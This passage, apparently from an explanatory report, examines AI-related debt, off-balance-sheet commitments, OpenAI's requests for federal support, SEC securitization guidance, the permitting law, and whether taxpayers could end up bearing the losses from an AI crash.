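| New AI-related debt by October 2026 (Fed) | over $680 billion | Leaves out some private deals |
| AI-related bonds from the biggest cloud companies in 2026 (Bank of England) | over $305 billion | Leaves out chip makers and data center operators |
| Outstanding public AI-related debt (Fed) | over $1.1 trillion | Leaves out private credit |
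| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven companies (Fed) | over $3 trillion | A maximum, with no discount for late payment |
| Debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the biggest cloud companies (Bank of England) | over $4 trillion | Adds debt to future commitments |

The $680 billion in borrowing is about five times the total for all of 2023. AI's share of new investment-grade debt issued by companies outside finance rose from under 6% to about 31% over the same period. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed counted public deals and some sales to large institutions but left out other private placements. The true total is therefore higher.

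The $3 trillion figure, which Fed governor Michael Barr cited in a speech in Milan on November 16, drew the most attention. It covers commitments by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started. The other $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and of contracts that require a company to pay for something even if it doesn't use it.

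Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt this total from the companies' filings and found that most of it is their own rent and orders, so it should not be read as hidden debt. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion, mostly from Nvidia. The Fed also added up future payments at face value, so rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, though at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $11.5 billion today. Still, a company's own rent can hurt it as much as a guarantee can, since Oracle, for example, has to pay for its data centers even if OpenAI doesn't pay Oracle.

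The risk is also spread unevenly. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt, Lichtenberg reported. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this includes lending to utilities and to rich companies such as Microsoft. The Fed still judged the banking system sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). It was less comfortable about other lenders, as hedge funds' borrowing was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013 and life insurers' leverage was high by historical standards, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*.

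Barr worried most that investors can't tell who holds the risk, which can make them sell everything at once when the mood changes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned of the same problem, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to spread trouble from one market to another. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) added that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to judge.

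Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week in November, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank of England found little damage in other markets. That is mildly reassuring, but no large AI borrower defaulted that week, so it doesn't show how markets would respond to a default.

In the fall, 20 of the 23 people the Fed surveyed (87%) named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from half in the spring. The sample is small, and Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) noted that their worries also included cyberattacks, so the result isn't only about debt.

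### Life insurers and state guaranty funds

The journalist David Dayen argues that a public rescue may already be built into the system (*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, 2026). Private credit firms own many AI-related assets. Many of their parent companies also own life insurers, which Dayen describes as dumping grounds for bad loans. If enough of those loans failed, an insurer could become insolvent, and state guaranty funds would then pay its policyholders.

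The Fed found that life insurers hold some of the riskier debt, which supports the first part of Dayen's argument. His argument also depends on losses large enough to make an insurer fail, and the Fed's figures don't show whether any insurer holds enough of the debt to lose that much.

Dayen is also only partly right to call the result a state bailout. Other insurers pay into the guaranty funds, usually after a failure and in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. The funds also limit what they cover, commonly to $250,000 for an annuity, a product that pays a regular income in retirement. Someone with a $400,000 annuity would have to claim the other $150,000 from whatever the failed insurer had left.

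Taxpayers can still end up paying part of the bill. Most states let insurers deduct some or all of these payments from their state taxes, often a fifth each year for five years. An insurer that pays $100 million under such a rule gets all of it back over five years, and the state loses that much revenue. States also cap what the funds can collect each year, often at around 2% of premiums, so a very large failure could take years to pay for, and the cost to taxpayers would mostly go unnoticed.

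### What would a crash cost?

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a stock market fall as severe as the dot-com crash would destroy over $20 trillion of American households' wealth. Investors in other countries would lose another $15 trillion. Gopinath expected Americans to spend less as a result, which would cut US economic growth by about two percentage points.

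The benefits so far look small by comparison. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes to imports. Adding the spending that comes from higher share prices brings the gain to about 0.6%, or nearly $200 billion a year.

These estimates don't really conflict, because Furman measured what the boom has added and Gopinath estimated the losses from a crash on the scale of 2000. Together they suggest that a halt in construction would do limited damage to the US economy, and that a fall in share prices is the larger danger. A milder fall would cost much less than Gopinath's figure.

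Some people think that even an overbuilt network of data centers would be worth having. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called AI an "industrial bubble" in October 2025 and argued that society keeps the useful inventions after such a bubble bursts. The telecom boom is the usual example. Later companies bought its unused fiber-optic cables cheaply and used them to carry the modern internet.

The comparison fits buildings and power connections, which can last for decades, as the cables did. It fits chips less well, because they age whether or not anyone uses them, and they make up more than half of the cost. The original investors also don't share in the later benefits. If a new owner bought the Jupiter site for $10 billion, it could offer cheap computing for years, but Blue Owl and the lenders would still have lost $11 billion.

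## Could taxpayers end up carrying the risk?

If OpenAI stopped paying its bills today, shareholders, lenders and insurers would take most of the losses, and state guaranty funds might pass a small part on to taxpayers. Federal taxpayers would carry much more of the risk if the government guaranteed the debt or felt forced to rescue a large AI company. Critics also worry about a federal stake in OpenAI and looser rules for companies that build data centers.

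### Did OpenAI ask for a guarantee?

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, which it presented as help for manufacturers, such as makers of power grid equipment.

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that companies need to finance AI chips. Under a federal backstop, taxpayers cover the loss if the borrower defaults. Friar retracted the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point."

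Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said the only loan guarantees the company had discussed were for chip factories in the United States. The national security case for guarantees is stronger for factories than for data centers, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. But more chip factories could also lower OpenAI's costs.

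David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He reasoned that the country had at least five leading AI companies, so others would replace any that failed. That makes sense if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes, but it's less convincing if a slump hits all of them at once.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured and wrote to the White House to ask whether it had plans for any "explicit or implicit backstop" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government had to intervene. She also argued that the loans and guarantees OpenAI had requested could prop up its data centers.

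The White House did not reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). In January 2026 she also wrote to Altman, accusing OpenAI of "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

The October letter supports Warren's claim that OpenAI wanted public money, but contains little evidence of a deliberate strategy to become too big to fail. Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded because it didn't cover the tax credit, which repays 35% of eligible investment. If data centers qualified, $10 billion of eligible spending would cost the government $3.5 billion, whether or not anyone defaulted.

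The government does not appear to have granted either request for OpenAI's data centers. At OpenAI's Ohio site, Nvidia provides the guarantee. But the government has lent money for power plants that serve other companies' data centers. In November 2025, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to help Constellation, a large and profitable power company, restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the electricity.

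### What would a guarantee cost?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data center at 9% interest. Each year it has a 5% chance of defaulting, in which case lenders would lose 60% of their money. If the government guarantees the loan, it takes on that loss, and lenders accept 5% interest.

| Per year | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
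| Interest the developer pays | $900 million | $500 million |
| Lenders' average loss | $300 million | $0 |
| Government's average loss | $0 | $300 million |
| Lenders' income after average losses | $600 million | $500 million |

The developer saves $400 million a year. The government loses an average of $300 million a year (5% of $6 billion), but it pays nothing in a typical year and $6 billion in the year of a default, so a guarantee can look free for a long time. If the default came during a slump, the government would have to pay just as its tax revenue was falling.

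Without the guarantee, lenders earn $100 million a year more than they would on a safe loan, even after expected losses, as compensation for taking the risk. With the guarantee, taxpayers take the risk without being paid for it. US budget rules include expected losses in the cost of a guarantee but leave out this extra $100 million, which makes guarantees look cheaper than they are.

The government could charge a fee for the guarantee. A fee of $300 million a year would cover the average loss and still leave the developer $100 million better off. At $400 million the developer would gain nothing, so a guarantee helps a borrower only if the government charges less for the risk than private lenders do.

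### A federal stake in OpenAI

In June, Chen (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the two sides had not settled the details of a possible deal. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the proposal would have other leading AI companies also put 5% of their shares into a public fund. Executives suggested modeling the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

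The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation in March. At the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion it would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. OpenAI is losing money, though, so a dividend is probably a long way off.

The plan would likely need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it. There seems to have been no agreement since. The government has bought a stake in a technology company before, paying $8.9 billion for 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

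If OpenAI gave the shares away, taxpayers would share in its gains and could lose only what they had received for free. The danger is that the government might later spend money to protect the shares. A president who had promised every citizen a share of OpenAI would find it harder to let the company fail. The government would also own part of a company whose products it reviews for safety. In the same weeks as the talks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model.

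Still, the government can rescue a company without already owning part of it. It held no shares in the insurer AIG before rescuing it in 2008, and took almost 80% of the company as a condition. A stake in OpenAI would add to the pressure on the government to bail it out, but the size of the damage from a default would probably matter more.

### Looser rules for data center debt

Some data center owners raise money through securitization. They put their buildings into a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them with customers' payments. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required companies that sell asset-backed securities to keep at least 5% of the risk, or $50 million on a $1 billion deal. The seller would then also lose money if the bonds weren't repaid.

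In July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, whether these rules applied to data centers. Six days later, the SEC's staff agreed that the rules did not apply to the kind of deal Latham described. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) explains the reasoning. The rules cover assets that turn into cash and then disappear, as a mortgage does once the borrower has repaid it, but a data center is still standing after its owner has repaid the bonds.

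The guidance also removes some reporting duties and a rule on conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) says this makes financing cheaper, though the firm has advised on nearly all such deals and has an interest in them.

The practical effect may be small. In a number of existing deals, sellers own all the shares in the company that issues the bonds, and this stake can be worth far more than 5%, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (2026). *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026) cites a Latham lawyer who said sellers couldn't get strong credit ratings without keeping a lot of the risk. The guidance also has no legal force, although companies had been following the rules only as a precaution.

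The market is also small. Companies sold $15.5 billion of these bonds in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020. Even if sales doubled in 2026, they would be less than 5% of the $680 billion in new AI-related debt that the Federal Reserve counted by October.

The guidance may not cover sites like Stargate's. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader warned that the answer could differ when most of the money for bondholders comes from a lease. It gave the example of a building with a single large tenant on a long lease, which is how Oracle rents Project Jupiter.

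The SEC has been relaxing some oversight, but in November it was scrutinizing what AI companies tell investors, amid concern over circular financing, according to PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026).

### The permitting law

Congress has also made it easier to build the power plants and transmission lines that data centers need. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1, according to Groetzinger's *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (2026). Trump signed it two days later.

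The law speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It cuts the time opponents have to sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). It also requires data centers to pay for costs that their heavy electricity use creates, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026), which described the bill before the final vote.

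Labor unions and the clean energy industry supported the bill, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, argued that the bill met every main demand of a coalition that wanted faster data center construction. The coalition had said that faster permits would lower project and electricity costs and help American companies lead in AI.

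Faster approvals could ease the power delays that worry Oracle at Project Jupiter, but a federal permitting law may not do much about local and state opposition there.

### Is deregulation a bailout?

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the bill a covert bailout, a term they take from the law professor Cheryl Block. Block distinguished this from an overt bailout, in which the government gives a company cash or guarantees its debts. In a covert bailout, the government helps a struggling business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, which hides the purpose and who benefits. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer accept that the bill did not explicitly charge taxpayers for rescuing AI companies, but argue that it could rescue them without doing so.

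Block developed this distinction after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when looser rules led to a bailout. Regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open under weaker standards, and some gambled on riskier loans. The government had insured their deposits, so taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion.

The permitting law differs from that case in two ways. AI companies were not failing when Congress passed it, since their sales were growing fast. The government also hasn't insured their debts, so the law did not change who would lose money if OpenAI defaulted. The law also helps wind farms and many other projects unrelated to AI.

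The SEC's guidance comes a little closer to putting taxpayers at risk, because it removes a protection against bad debt. But investors would bear the extra losses, and taxpayers would be affected only if those losses caused insurers or banks to fail. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also object to the White House urging agencies in November to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. That could shift costs from AI companies to the victims of hacks, which is a serious concern but separate from the risk to taxpayers.

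Most of this seems closer to a subsidy or favor than a bailout. Critics argue more convincingly that easier permits and cheaper financing let companies build and borrow more, so if demand for AI then disappoints, there will be more bad debt and more pressure for a real bailout.

### The White House and Nvidia's board

An implicit guarantee exists when investors believe the government would rescue a company, though no law or contract requires it to. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the classic example. Their bonds carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but investors lent to them at low interest rates for decades because they expected a rescue. In 2008 the government took control of both companies. It put in about $190 billion, although it later collected more than that in dividends.

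In November 2026 the White House intervened at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12, and within hours his allies were lobbying for his return. Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang, and Vance worked to secure assurances from the administration for the board, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Stanciuc (2026), *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. The board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned.

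Nvidia's shares fell after Huang left. Trump said the fall had made the board easier to convince. The shares rose when Huang returned and lost part of that gain on November 24.

One reading is that the government now treats Nvidia as too important to fail. A president who gets involved in choosing a company's chief executive, and talks about its share price while doing so, might also step in if the company ran out of money. Lenders could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's promises, including its guarantee in Ohio, are safer than they look.

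The other reading is that the intervention cost no public money and included no promise to pay anyone's debts. Nvidia was highly profitable and did not need a rescue. Presidents often pressure large companies, and wanting a particular person in charge is very different from paying off a company's lenders.

The second reading fits the evidence better so far. The rise in Nvidia's shares doesn't show which reading is right, because investors may just have thought that Huang was good at the job. Borrowing costs would be better evidence, since an implicit guarantee should make a company's debt cheaper to insure even when its business hasn't improved. Oracle's debt was still expensive to insure on the day Huang resigned, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that Washington would rescue the company. But that price predates the intervention, and investors may have changed their minds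 since.

### Should the government support AI companies?

Supporters of public help argue first from national security. The armed forces and intelligence agencies want the best AI, and China's government supports its own industry. Trump presented the permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). On this view, if private funding runs short, the United States could lose its lead in a technology that matters for defense and might not get it back.

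There is also an economic case for government support. The government can borrow more cheaply than any AI company, so its support would make each data center cheaper to finance. Private investors also ignore benefits they can't charge for, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use, so they may build too little. And if an OpenAI default threatened to set off a crash like the one Gita Gopinath described, a rescue might cost the government less than the tax revenue it would lose in the recession.

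The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a company has a project with an even chance of gaining $8 billion or losing $10 billion. On average it would lose $1 billion, so it shouldn't go ahead. But if the company expects the government to cover $6 billion of any loss, it would gain $2 billion on average, while taxpayers would lose $3 billion.

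People on both the left and the right share this worry. Warren supports loan guarantees in general but objects when taxpayers take the risk and shareholders keep the profits. Gerald Epstein, a left-leaning economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has long argued that rescuing big banks encourages them to gamble again. On the right, Sacks argued that the market would replace a failed AI company. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, suggested that the government's stake in Intel was a step toward socialism.

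Past federal lending supports both sides of the argument. The Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid it years early. The department also guaranteed a loan of about $535 million to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011. Taxpayers lost most of the money at Solyndra but got only interest from Tesla, which became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Fees or shares would have given them a better deal, which is the best argument for taking a stake in any company that receives a future guarantee.

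The security argument supports keeping the data centers running much more than it supports protecting the people who paid for them. If OpenAI went bankrupt, its shareholders could lose everything and its lenders could take losses while another company ran the same machines. The government could pay to keep essential sites open during the handover without repaying old debts. A handover would be harder if many AI companies failed together and nobody wanted to take over the sites, but even then the government could buy the sites at a low price.
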